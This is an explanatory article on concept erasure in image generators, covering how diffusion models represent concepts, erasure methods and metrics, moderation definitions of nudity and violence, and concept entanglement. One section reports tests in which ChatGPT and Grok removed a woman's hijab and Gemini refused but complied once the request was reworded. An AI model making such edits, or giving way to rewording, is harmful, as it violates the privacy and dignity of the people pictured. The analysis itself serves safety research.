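# Removing a harmful concept from an AI model when it shares features with benign ones

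## How image and language models hold concepts, and what removing one means

Concept erasure changes a trained AI model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Developers use it mainly on image generators, to stop them producing nudity, gore or copies of a living artist's style. Related methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from language models. Erasure is needed because image generators learn from enormous collections of captioned web pictures that nobody can check in full, and the finished model can reproduce whatever they contain. Like most erasure methods, *VisualErase* (2026) aims to remove one designated concept while keeping the model's ability to generate everything else.

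Nudity shows why the second half of that aim is hard. Suppose a company removes nudity, the target concept, from an image generator that schools will use. The generator must still draw the target's neighbours, which are benign concepts close to it, such as swimmers, anatomy plates and marble statues. A bicycle can serve as a control concept because it has nothing to do with nudity. If the bicycles come out worse too, the company has damaged the model in general. If only the statues come out worse, the removal was too broad. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a failure. In one example from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), an automatic safety grader classed a generated picture of a white female statue as a breach of its nudity policy.

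### From a prompt to a picture

Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image generator. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and then makes new pictures by starting from noise alone. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduces the design, which works on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder combines two networks, an encoder that compresses the picture and a decoder that restores it. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder makes each side eight times smaller and keeps four numbers at every position, so a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions (16,384 numbers).

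During training, a program mixes random noise into the compressed picture, and the main network, the denoiser, has to predict the noise that went in. Training pushes down the average squared error of that prediction:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

In this formula, ε is the noise, z_t is the compressed picture with noise at strength t, τ(y) is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction.

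1. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, a model that other researchers had already trained to match pictures with captions. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, give the size of its output as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. The program fills the 64-by-64 grid with random noise.
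3. The denoiser predicts the noise in the grid, and the program subtracts a little of it. This step repeats, typically around 50 times.
4. The autoencoder's second half turns the cleaned grid back into a full-sized picture.

The prompt enters at step 3, and the program usually amplifies its effect through classifier-free guidance, which *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail. The denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The program subtracts the second from the first, which leaves roughly what the prompt contributes. It then multiplies this difference by a guidance scale (7.5 in an example on the model card) and adds the result to the prediction without the prompt.

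Inside the denoiser, the words reach the picture through cross-attention. Each position in the grid produces a query vector, and each token of the prompt produces a key vector and a value vector. Rombach and colleagues' formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q comes from the picture, K and V come from the text, and d is the length of the vectors. The program compares a position's query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one (this is what softmax does), and gives the position the weighted average of the values. With the prompt "a marble statue in a park", a position where the torso is forming might put a weight of 0.6 on "statue", 0.3 on "marble" and the remainder on the other tokens. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) lists such layers in Stable Diffusion at grid sizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8, so the words act on both fine detail and broad layout. The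 weights also make useful maps. For Imagen, a different diffusion model, *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays them as masks over the picture, with one region for "bear" and another for "bird".

Editing cross-attention lets a developer change how the word "nude" affects the image without altering the rest of the denoiser. But much of the model's ability to draw a body must lie in those unaltered parts, and other words can still activate it.

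Fan and colleagues point out that newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use transformers in which text and picture pass through shared attention layers, so Flux has no separate cross-attention layers for an erasure method to edit. Black Forest Labs (2026), the developer of Flux, placed FLUX 3 on the EU market in July 2026. Autoregressive generators predict a picture in successive parts instead of removing noise, and *SACE* (2026) applies erasure to one of them.

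### Reading a concept off an activation

A researcher can inspect a network's activations, but no part of these networks is labelled as the place where nudity is stored. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a layer's activation is a block with a height, a width and a depth, and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) treats it as one list of numbers for each position in the picture. The lists change at every denoising step. A neuron is a single unit of the layer and supplies one number in the list.

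One neuron is often a poor guide to a concept, partly because it may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look at directions. An activation is a list of numbers, one per neuron. If the list has four entries, each activation is a point in a four-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space, defined by a fixed weight for each neuron. The dot product measures how far an activation lies along the arrow. It is the sum of each entry in the activation multiplied by the matching weight.

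In an invented layer with four neurons (real ones have hundreds or thousands), the direction for nudity might be (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). A simple detector flags nudity when the dot product of the layer's activations and this direction exceeds a threshold of 3.

| Picture | Activation | Dot product | After subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude figure | (3, 1, 4, −1) | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Marble statue | (2, −2, 3, 2) | 3.6 | 0.6 |
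| Swimmer | (2, 1, 1, −1) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Mountain | (−0.5, 3, 0.5, 2) | 0.1 | −2.9 |

For the nude figure the sum is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The statue's sum is also above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 4 would stop the statue from being flagged, but its activation would still have a large component along the nudity direction, so weakening that direction inside the model would change the statue's activation too.

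One way to find a concept's direction is to average the activations for many inputs with the concept, average those for many inputs without it, and take the difference. Another is to train a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe takes the activation h of one layer and computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each label. Training adjusts only W and b, not the model. Probes can be used at many points in the network.

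A probe can mislead because a layer has so many numbers that the probe may find a pattern by luck, and because an activation can contain information that the model never uses. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, guarded against both problems when they tested whether Stable Diffusion separates the main object of a picture from its background. They trained probes on activations from 246 generated pictures and tested them on 371 others. At the last denoising step, the area that the probes marked had an average overlap with the object of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best probe reached only 0.30 on a copy of the network with random weights, so luck does not explain the result.

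To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the object's outline sideways and up or down, then changed the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. In the new pictures, the object had largely moved to match, with a median overlap of 0.69, against 0.46 for the baseline. This is good evidence that a model can use a direction to generate its pictures. But the experiment tested only simple geometry, and the researchers had removed sexually explicit and violent pictures from their data by hand, so it doesn't show whether nudity has an equally clear direction.

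A language model works on text alone. The usual kind predicts the next token from the tokens before it, adds that token to the text and repeats. The prompt and answer go through the same stack of layers, with no separate denoiser for the prompt to steer, and each token has its own activation at each layer. Otherwise, researchers can use the same tools as on image models. They typically put a probe after every layer, as *LPASS* (2025) describes, to read some property of the text, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) applies the averaging method to a less common kind of language model, which produces text by denoising. It finds directions that track how far the denoising has come, then pushes activations along them to see whether the output changes. The biggest difference is in the concept to be removed, which in a language model is usually a body of facts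 and procedures, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. The benign concepts closest to that example are the parts of ordinary biology that a student needs.

### Four places to intervene

A developer can intervene before training, in the trained model's weights, while the model is generating output, or on the output itself. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) both group methods in roughly this way.

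One way to remove a concept is to filter it out of the training data. A model that never trains on nude pictures should be worse at producing them. But applying a new filter to an existing model requires retraining it, which is expensive, and filters miss things. Schramowski and colleagues also argue against removing such material completely, because a model needs some knowledge of it to be steered away from it.

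One way to remove a concept is to **change the weights**, the numbers the network learned in training. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, can adjust them to steer the model away from the target concept. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) classifies these methods by whether they need only a few words describing the target or pictures as well. Other methods skip training and calculate new weights directly. *Empty SPACE* (2026) does this for the matrices that produce keys and values, so that the words for the target produce the vectors of a harmless substitute.

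**Some methods edit activations or predictions while the model runs.** Schramowski and colleagues have the denoiser make a third noise prediction, based on a list of unwanted things such as "nudity" and "blood", and steer each step away from it. The weights don't change, so whoever controls the program can switch the steering off.

Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker, an image classifier that checks pictures after the model has made them and withholds the ones it flags. The checker doesn't reduce the model's abilities, but a user who runs the model on their own computer can delete the checker.

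Developers combine these methods. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes three of the four for the FLUX.2 models. The company filtered nude and pornographic material out of the training data, fine-tuned the models to suppress certain concepts, and supplies filters to people who run the models.

Concept erasure includes changes to a model's weights and interventions while the model is running. Unlearning is a broader set of methods for removing knowledge or abilities, though it originally meant undoing the influence of particular training examples, often for privacy. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) stress the difference between concept erasure and unlearning. They also point out that concept erasure assumes concepts are at least partly separate inside the model. If nudity and statues share most of their representation, it may be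 impossible to remove one without affecting the other.

### Two aims and how researchers measure them

Fan and colleagues treat erasing a concept while preserving others as a constrained optimization problem. The loss L_e falls as the target concept disappears, and the loss L_p rises as other concepts get worse. Each weight update should lower L_e as much as possible without raising L_p by more than a small tolerance. When lowering L_e would raise L_p, a tolerance of zero can stop the erasure, so the method accepts a little damage to other concepts.

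Researchers test the outcome by dividing their examples into a forget set, which contains the target, and a retain set, which contains what should survive. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) gives the standard measures for an image classifier, whose accuracy should drop sharply on the forget set and stay high on the retain set. It also runs linear probes on the model after unlearning. If a probe can still identify the forgotten class from the model's activations, the method has achieved suppression, which means the target stops appearing but the model can still represent it.

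An image generator produces pictures without class labels, so a separate classifier has to identify what they show. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, built from 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. Its unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures in which the classifier does not recognise the target, even though the prompt requested it. If a model gets 100 requests for Van Gogh's style and the classifier finds that style in 8 of the results, unlearning accuracy is 92%. A ruined model that produces only grey fog would score 100%, so two other measures are needed to check whether the model can still produce other concepts. In-domain retain accuracy is the share of correct pictures for other concepts of the same type, in this case the other 59 styles. Cross-domain retain accuracy is the same measure for concepts of another type, such as dogs and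 horses. These two measures correspond only loosely to neighbours and controls. Some of the 59 styles are close to Van Gogh's and others are nothing like it, so an average over all of them can hide severe damage to the closest.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a text, and it needs no list of classes. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it for judging captions. CLIP turns the picture and the text into vectors, and the score depends on the cosine of the angle between them. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as 2.5 × max(cosine, 0), so a cosine of 0.3 yields a score of 0.75. Many papers on erasure instead report the cosine times 100, which would give the same picture a score of 30. Schramowski and colleagues use a CLIP distance, for which lower is better.

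FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares whole collections of pictures. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proposed it. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a vector, and the calculation summarises the real pictures and the generated ones by their means (m₁, m₂) and covariances (C₁, C₂), which describe how the vectors spread:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

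Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one number per picture, the formula becomes the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, so means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give an FID of 2. A lower FID is better. Researchers usually compute FID and CLIP scores on captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Few of those scenes contain anatomy plates or marble nudes, so a model could lose the ability to draw both and still score nearly the same.

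The most common test for the target concept itself is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues assembled. They took 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and searched Lexica, a site that collects prompts people have typed into Stable Diffusion. For each keyword they kept the prompts for up to 250 of the best-matching pictures, which left 4,703 prompts after they removed duplicates. The search matched pictures and ignored the wording, so most of the prompts look harmless, and an automatic rating of their language found only 1.5% of them toxic. I2P is therefore a fair test of whether a model produces unwanted content that nobody plainly requested. It also means that a given prompt may never produce a harmful picture, so someone has to judge each result, and Zhang and colleagues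 object that I2P does not define an objective line between safe and unsafe.

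## What counts as nudity or violence

A developer who wants to erase nudity from a model first has to decide what to remove, because the word can mean three things. It can mean a visible property of a picture, such as uncovered skin. It can mean a category of content, such as pornography, which people recognise partly by what a picture shows and partly by what they think it is for. It can also mean a harm, such as degrading someone or exposing them without their consent. "Violence" can likewise mean a visible property such as blood, a category of content such as gore, or a harm such as incitement or mockery of the dead.

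An intimate photograph that a former partner posts online shows uncovered skin, most people would call it sexually explicit, and it harms the person in it. These three often occur together, but many pictures show uncovered skin without causing harm, and some harmful pictures show none.

| Picture | Visible property | Category | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast examination photograph | Uncovered breast | Medical | None, if the patient agreed to publication |
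| Renaissance nude | Uncovered skin, in paint | Art | None that most viewers would recognise |
| Surgical scene | Blood and open tissue | Medical, though some platforms class it as gore | None, if the patient agreed |
| News photograph of a war victim | Blood and wounds | News or gore | Depends on the caption and on who publishes it |
| Clothed photograph edited without consent | Possibly none | Possibly none | The person never agreed to the edit |

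A nudity filter can easily miss a photograph edited to remove a woman's hijab. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a Muslim woman crossing a street. She wore a hijab and a full-length dress in the original, but in Odoul's version her hair was visible and her arms were bare. It is unclear what software made the change. Hair and bare arms are not nudity in the ordinary sense, so a generator that could not draw a naked body could still have made the picture.

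Training data also contain harms of this kind. In *Large image datasets*, Birhane and Prabhu (2020) used a classifier to help them search ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, for misogynistic pictures. The classifier gave each photograph a probability for labels such as "porn" and "sexy", and they added these into one score. The class of bikini pictures averaged 0.859 out of 1 and included 24 confirmed photographs by voyeurs on beaches. With an average that high, the ordinary bikini pictures must have scored high as well. The score could lead the researchers to the class, but someone still had to find the 24 photographs by eye, because a woman photographed in secret by a stranger may be wearing the same bikini as a woman who posed for the camera.

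### Definitions that a program can apply

Erasure researchers need a definition that a program can apply to thousands of pictures. For nudity they often use a list of body parts. NudeNet, an openly available detector, marks each part it finds with a confidence score. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) use it in *SAEmnesia* to compare erasure methods on the I2P prompts. They drop detections with a confidence below 0.6 and count the rest under eight labels: armpits, belly, buttocks, feet, female breasts, female genitalia, male breasts and male genitalia.

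Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any erasure produces 743 detections, and 381 of them are armpits, bellies and feet. An erasure method called FMN (Forget-Me-Not) reduces the total to 424, of which 219 are still these body parts. All three are visible on a swimmer, so the total overstates the amount of nudity.

A long list of body parts can help detect nudity, since a naked person usually shows a belly too and the detector may miss the other exposed parts. But the choice of list can change which method looks better. Of the methods ESD-u and Receler, ESD-u has fewer total detections (123 against 160), but Receler has fewer (25 against 32) if only female breasts and the genitals of either sex count.

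Other tools classify the whole picture instead of detecting body parts, and the category they look for is usually called NSFW ("not safe for work"). In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three such classifiers on photographs of people that they assumed were safe, so every flag counted as a false alarm. One classifier, built on CLIP and supplied with the LAION-5B dataset, flagged only one of the 11,685 pictures without people that they used for comparison. In a collection of captioned web photographs, it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.66% of the pictures of men. Most of the women were doing something ordinary, such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera.

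To find out what triggered the flags, Leu and colleagues hid random parts of a picture and recorded how the score changed. The most important area was usually a face, especially a woman's. In one photograph, the classifier's score depended on a woman's face even though the man beside her showed far more bare skin. The classifier evidently wasn't measuring bare skin. Perhaps it had learned what tends to appear in pornography, including women's faces.

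The audit also tested Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which compares the CLIP vector of a finished picture with the vectors of 17 unwanted concepts that its developers have not disclosed. The checker showed a smaller gap between women and men (5.5% against 4.1%), but it wrongly flagged food, including sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. The audit measured only false alarms, because the researchers had no reliable set of explicit pictures for measuring misses, so it doesn't establish which classifier is best overall. The results also depend on the collection of pictures. On COCO photographs, the LAION classifier's rate for women was much lower, at 5.1%, while its rate for men was slightly higher, at 0.8%.

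Medical photographs cause similar trouble. For The Guardian's *There Is No Standard* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through commercial moderation tools, including a US National Cancer Institute picture that demonstrates a breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible rating for "raciness". Microsoft's classified it as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". The companies may have changed their tools since, but the results are still useful because the errors differ in kind. Amazon's label is defensible as a description of a visible property, and the company told the journalists that its service returns labels without judging whether a picture is appropriate. Microsoft's tool put the picture in a category where it doesn't belong.

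One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested Microsoft's tool on himself. He scored below 22% for raciness with a bare chest. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, which covered more of his skin, and to 99% when the bra was held next to him instead. Abeba Birhane, who had studied ImageNet, told the newspaper, "You cannot have one single uncontested definition of raciness."

### Art, pornography and gore

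A Renaissance nude is hard for these tools to classify because the usual definition of pornography depends on purpose. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, quote a dictionary that defines it by the intention to arouse erotic rather than aesthetic feelings. They tested three classifiers, including a version of NudeNet that only labels images safe or unsafe. Among paintings and other works from before 1800 that show nude women, NudeNet flagged 10% and OpenNSFW2, which Yahoo uses, flagged 51%. The classifiers flagged contemporary art more often overall. The researchers worked with a campaign group to collect 143 works that social media platforms had taken down, and the three classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of them.

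The researchers then retrained all three classifiers on examples of art and pornography. The retrained classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new examples from the same two sources, but they still classified only about 60% of the censored works as safe. Riccio and colleagues suggest that visual information alone may not be enough to distinguish these works from pornography.

Their next experiment complicates that conclusion. They had CLIP compare each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn", and this method passed 84.7% of the censored works. Because the phrases were the same for every picture, CLIP had no extra information about who had made a work or why. Some of the difference between the art and the pornography must therefore have been visible in the pictures, and the retrained classifiers had failed to use it. However, CLIP caught only 82.8% of the pornography,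 while two of the original classifiers had caught about 95%. The test also assumes that every work by an artist is safe, which the researchers admit is a simplification, since some artists deliberately blur the line.

NudeNet has no label for wounds, so detecting violence requires other tools. Some classifiers are built to recognise several kinds of unsafe image. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight image classifiers, five conventional and three built on models that can answer questions about a picture. Three of the researchers labelled 10,000 real and AI-generated images as safe or unsafe, across 11 categories of unsafe content. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, did best overall. The classifiers' success varied greatly between categories.

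Art also caused problems in the opposite direction. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to turn unsafe pictures into artistic versions with the same shapes. The classifier Q16 recognised one original as unsafe but classified some of its variations as safe. Whether that is a mistake depends on the definition of unsafe content. A painting of a massacre may show the same wounds as a photograph of one, and *UnsafeBench* leaves open whether unsafe content remains unsafe when it becomes art. For the labels, the researchers ignored the artistic form and judged each picture by its content and intention, though labellers have to guess the intention from the picture. As a practical workaround, the detector that Qu and colleagues built lets users choose which categories count as unsafe.

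### Rules with exceptions

Platforms that employ human moderators have had to write down their definitions, which mix properties, categories and harms. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* starts with visible body parts, in AI-generated images as well as photographs, and makes exceptions for real-world art and some medical, educational and awareness-raising content. Its stated reason for removing sexual imagery by default is to prevent a harm, the sharing of pictures of minors or of adults who didn't consent. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* addresses that harm directly by banning intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them. A moderator can't tell from the picture alone whether it breaks this rule.

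Whether nudity is allowed also depends on the audience. Meta bans nudity from adverts even where its general rules permit it, and it bars advertisers from showing female nipples in a health context to users aged 18 or younger.

Whether the surgical scene counts as violence depends on the platform. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* bans videos of exposed organs, bones or muscle only "in non-medical contexts". The dating app Bumble's *Violent or Graphic Content* has no such exception and prohibits graphic imagery of medical procedures. *Graphic Violence*, from the music-making platform BandLab, counts both surgery and distressing scenes from war zones as gore. The policies treat the same kind of image differently, presumably in part because people on a dating app have less use for pictures of surgery.

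Meta leaves some graphic imagery, such as war photographs, up behind a warning screen, but removes the same imagery if the person posting it expresses pleasure in the suffering. The company has also debated how much a good purpose should count. Meta's *policy forum minutes Jun 6 2023* (2023) set out two options for graphic videos of human rights abuses. The recommended option was to keep the existing policy of removing videos of dismemberment, exposed organs or charred bodies by default, with exceptions for newsworthy cases. The alternative was to allow such videos by default, with a warning, when people shared them to raise awareness.

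An exception to a rule is of little use if the program enforcing the rule can't recognise when it applies. *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concerns an Instagram post from Brazil in October 2020. The post was a pink image with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, each with a short description. Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook's rules, which also covered Instagram, expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness, but a nudity classifier removed the post automatically. The classifier had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board took up the case and after the October awareness campaign had ended.

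The Board accepted that a platform needs automatic detection but objected to relying on it alone, and asked for better recognition of text on images. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the company introduced an improved system in July 2021. Over 30 days in 2023, it helped send human reviewers a further 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. Text can therefore supply some of the context that a picture lacks, although in these cases the system used it only to refer posts to a person.

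The list of body parts could be unfair even if it were enforced better. In a later ruling reported by DIGIT, the Board found that Meta's nudity policies create greater barriers to expression for women, trans and non-binary people, despite exceptions for breastfeeding, protests and gender confirmation surgery.

### A headscarf and a dress

After Odoul's post, the Guardian tested whether AI assistants would remove religious dress from pictures, and published the results on 1 October 2026. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) gives a detailed account. The reporter, Johana Bhuiyan, gave four assistants an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini replied that it could not remove clothing or head coverings from pictures of people without their consent, but when asked to make the woman look more "western", it produced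 a picture of her with her hair uncovered. Claude, which does not generate or edit images, replied that it would not make such an edit. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

ChatGPT and Grok both refused when the Guardian asked them to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that taking off a hijab changes a head covering, while taking off a dress would expose the body. Grok offered a "less explicit version", in which underwear might replace the dress.

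Both assistants were applying a rule about a visible property, which is fairly consistent but makes little sense as a rule about harm. Uncovering a woman's hair in a picture can violate her privacy if she covers it for religious reasons, as ChatGPT's output acknowledged later in the exchange. Gemini's refusal mentioned consent, which is the right consideration, but the woman in this picture did not exist, so she could not consent to anything. Changing the wording then got the same result without any consent. SmarterArticles also points out that the test harmed no real person. A handful of requests can show that an assistant can make the edit, but not how often it would.

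Some evidence suggests that the problem is wider. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with generated hair. The letter gives few details of the method, but a headshot service that does this alters a real person's photograph in a way that nudity detectors aren't designed to flag.

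### The argument from identical pictures

If the concept to be removed is a harm, understanding the model better may not be enough to remove it.

1. Whether a picture is harmful can depend on its purpose and on consent.
2. Two requests can call for the same picture even though one has a harmful purpose, or lacks consent, and the other does not.
3. An edit to how a model represents a picture affects that picture in the same way whoever asked for it and why.
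4. So no edit of this kind can block the harmful request and still serve the harmless one.

The first premise is only that harm *can* depend on these things, and the breast examination photograph is enough to establish it. The photograph does no harm in a leaflet if the patient agreed to appear there, but it does serious harm if somebody stole it from her medical file. The premise is compatible with the view that certain pictures degrade the people in them whatever anyone agreed to, because of how they depict them. Riccio and colleagues list objectification among the typical marks of pornography, and objectification may be visible.

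As an example of the second premise, a nurse who wants an illustration for that leaflet and a man who wants a picture to humiliate a colleague might both ask for a realistic photograph of a woman examining her breast. The generator starts from random noise and will rarely make exactly the same picture twice, but the same pictures could satisfy both people. How often this happens is an empirical question. The classifiers that Riccio and colleagues retrained separated most of the older art from the pornography, which suggests that the two kinds of picture differ in many cases, and the argument applies only where they overlap.

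When people request the same picture for both harmful and legitimate reasons, a rule based only on the picture has to allow all the requests or block them all. If a share p of the requests is harmful, allowing them all is wrong in a share p of cases and blocking them all is wrong in a share 1 − p, so the rule's error rate can't be lower than the smaller of the two. For example, if 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the rule either allows those 30 or blocks the 970 legitimate ones. A better detector doesn't help, because the detector is already right about what the picture shows.

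None of this applies when the target is a visible property. Two identical pictures contain the same amount of uncovered skin, so a developer can aim to remove uncovered nipples without contradiction, though this would also remove the breast examination leaflet. A category such as pornography falls in between to the extent that its definition depends on intention.

The third premise is the weakest for a real image generator. A classifier that checks finished pictures takes only the picture as input, but the denoiser uses both the noisy picture and the prompt, so its activations can differ between two requests even if the results would look alike. An edit to cross-attention could, in principle, treat the word "leaflet" differently from an insult. The argument rules out only an edit that depends on the picture alone, or one that must distinguish between two requests with the same wording.

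Besides the picture, a system can use the prompt, possibly some information about the user, and, in an editing tool, the source image. Each of these helps with some cases.

The prompt helps when people are open about what they want, as most people with a legitimate purpose are. Meta's improved reading of text on breast cancer posts worked similarly. But a user can leave out the purpose or invent one, and the Gemini test shows that a little rewording may be enough. The I2P prompts also show that harmless wording can still produce a harmful picture.

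A company that knows who its users are can treat identical requests differently. It could allow anatomical nudity on a medical school's account and block it on a primary school's, but it still wouldn't know what a medical student did with the picture afterwards. Meta can remove a war photograph because of a cruel caption, since its moderators see the two together, whereas an image generator produces a picture before anyone writes a caption for it.

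The source image is the best clue when a clothed photograph is edited without consent. An editing tool can detect that a user has uploaded a photograph of a person and asked to remove a garment. It can refuse such requests without a definition of nudity, whether the garment is a dress or a hijab. But it can't determine whether the person agreed. Refusing every such request also blocks a woman who wants to edit her own photograph, while accepting the user's word lets through anyone willing to lie.

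A company that offers its model as an online service can run these checks by looking at accounts and uploaded photographs. A developer who releases a model for download can't rely on such checks, because users can remove them. They can instead try to erase a property or a category from the weights as a stand-in for the harm, but must then decide how much of the model's ability to depict anatomy plates and statues it is acceptable to lose.

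## What it means for two concepts to be entangled

How much of that ability a model loses in an erasure depends on how closely the concepts are connected. Researchers call such connections entanglement, but they use the word for at least four different relations, and evidence of one is often weak evidence of another.

Two concepts are entangled in meaning if one contains or presupposes the other. The concept of a nude figure contains the concept of a figure, for example, and surgery presupposes a patient. They are entangled in the data if they tend to appear together in the training examples, as blood and operating theatres do. They are entangled in the representation if the model's activations for them overlap, perhaps because both have a large component along the same direction. They are entangled in effect if intervening on one changes what the model does with the other.

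Erasure papers often combine several kinds of relation between concepts. The erasure method *GrOCE* (2025) treats concepts as a graph whose links stand for similarity, hierarchy and co-occurrence. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that separates these relations, covering objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, narrow concepts within broader ones, and word pairs such as "sun and moon".

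### Cases that separate the relations

Every living person has a skeleton, so people and bones are connected in meaning, but few photographs show both. Training a model on photographs therefore does little to make it represent the two together.

Erasing one concept need not affect another that is connected to it in the training data. Amara and colleagues took pairs of words, such as "sun" and "moon", erased one of each pair from Stable Diffusion, then asked for pictures of the other and had CLIP identify the results. CLIP recognised the other concept in 88.5% of pictures before any erasure, 86.1% after erasure with UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly, and 57.5% after erasure with Receler, which trains small added modules. The two concepts appear together equally often in the training data whichever method is used, so their connection there cannot by itself explain the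 difference between the methods. Part of the difference exists because UCE erases less thoroughly. When the prompt used a synonym or paraphrase of the erased word, CLIP still recognised the erased concept in 31.4% of UCE's pictures, against 12.6% of Receler's.

Concepts can overlap in the representation without being related in meaning, as when Stable Diffusion's safety checker wrongly flags sausages. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure methods that learn the target from reference pictures may similarly suppress unrelated concepts that share a shape or pose with the target.

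Erasing one concept can also affect another when none of the other relations hold between them. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erasing a concept usually damaged only a few others. But two concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells), were sensitive to the erasure of any concept, probably because they are fragile. A researcher who erased a breed of dog and then tested only oboes might conclude that the model stores dogs and oboes together.

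### Which inferences are safe

If one concept includes another, completely erasing the broader one must also remove the narrower one. A model that can't draw any figure, for example, can't draw a nude one. Erasing the narrower concept doesn't necessarily remove the broader one, since a model that can't draw nudes might still draw clothed figures perfectly well. No single measure of overlap can therefore predict the damage, because the overlap between two directions is the same in either order, while erasing one concept may damage the other without the reverse being true.

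Two concepts that occur together in the training data do not necessarily overlap in the model's representation. Most such concepts also occur apart, which allows the model to learn to separate them. If every wound in the training pictures were bloody, the model would have no example of a wound without blood to learn from. Even when the data does include separate examples, the model may not have learned the distinction, so it has to be measured.

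Inferring an edit's effect from the model's representations is safe when the edit is simple and its location is known. Suppose an edit deletes the component of an activation h along a unit vector u. The new activation is h − (h·u)u, so the edit moves the activation by a distance of |h·u|. In the invented layer described earlier, the marble statue had a dot product of 3.6 with the nudity direction and the mountain had 0.1, so the edit would move the statue's activation 36 times as far. If the dot product were zero at every position and every denoising step, the picture wouldn't change. Otherwise, the effect on the picture depends on how later layers process the altered activation.

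Methods that retrain the model don't allow such a calculation, and their effects can differ enormously even on the same starting model. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained a classifier to sort photographs into 20 broad groups, each with five classes. They then made it forget one class, aquarium fish, while trying to keep the other four classes in the fish group. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy on new photographs.

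| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | The remaining 95 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| GDR | 8.7 | 22.3 | 79.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE reduced accuracy on the other fish classes to nearly zero. Average accuracy over all 99 retained classes would barely show this, because it falls only from about 85% to 79%.

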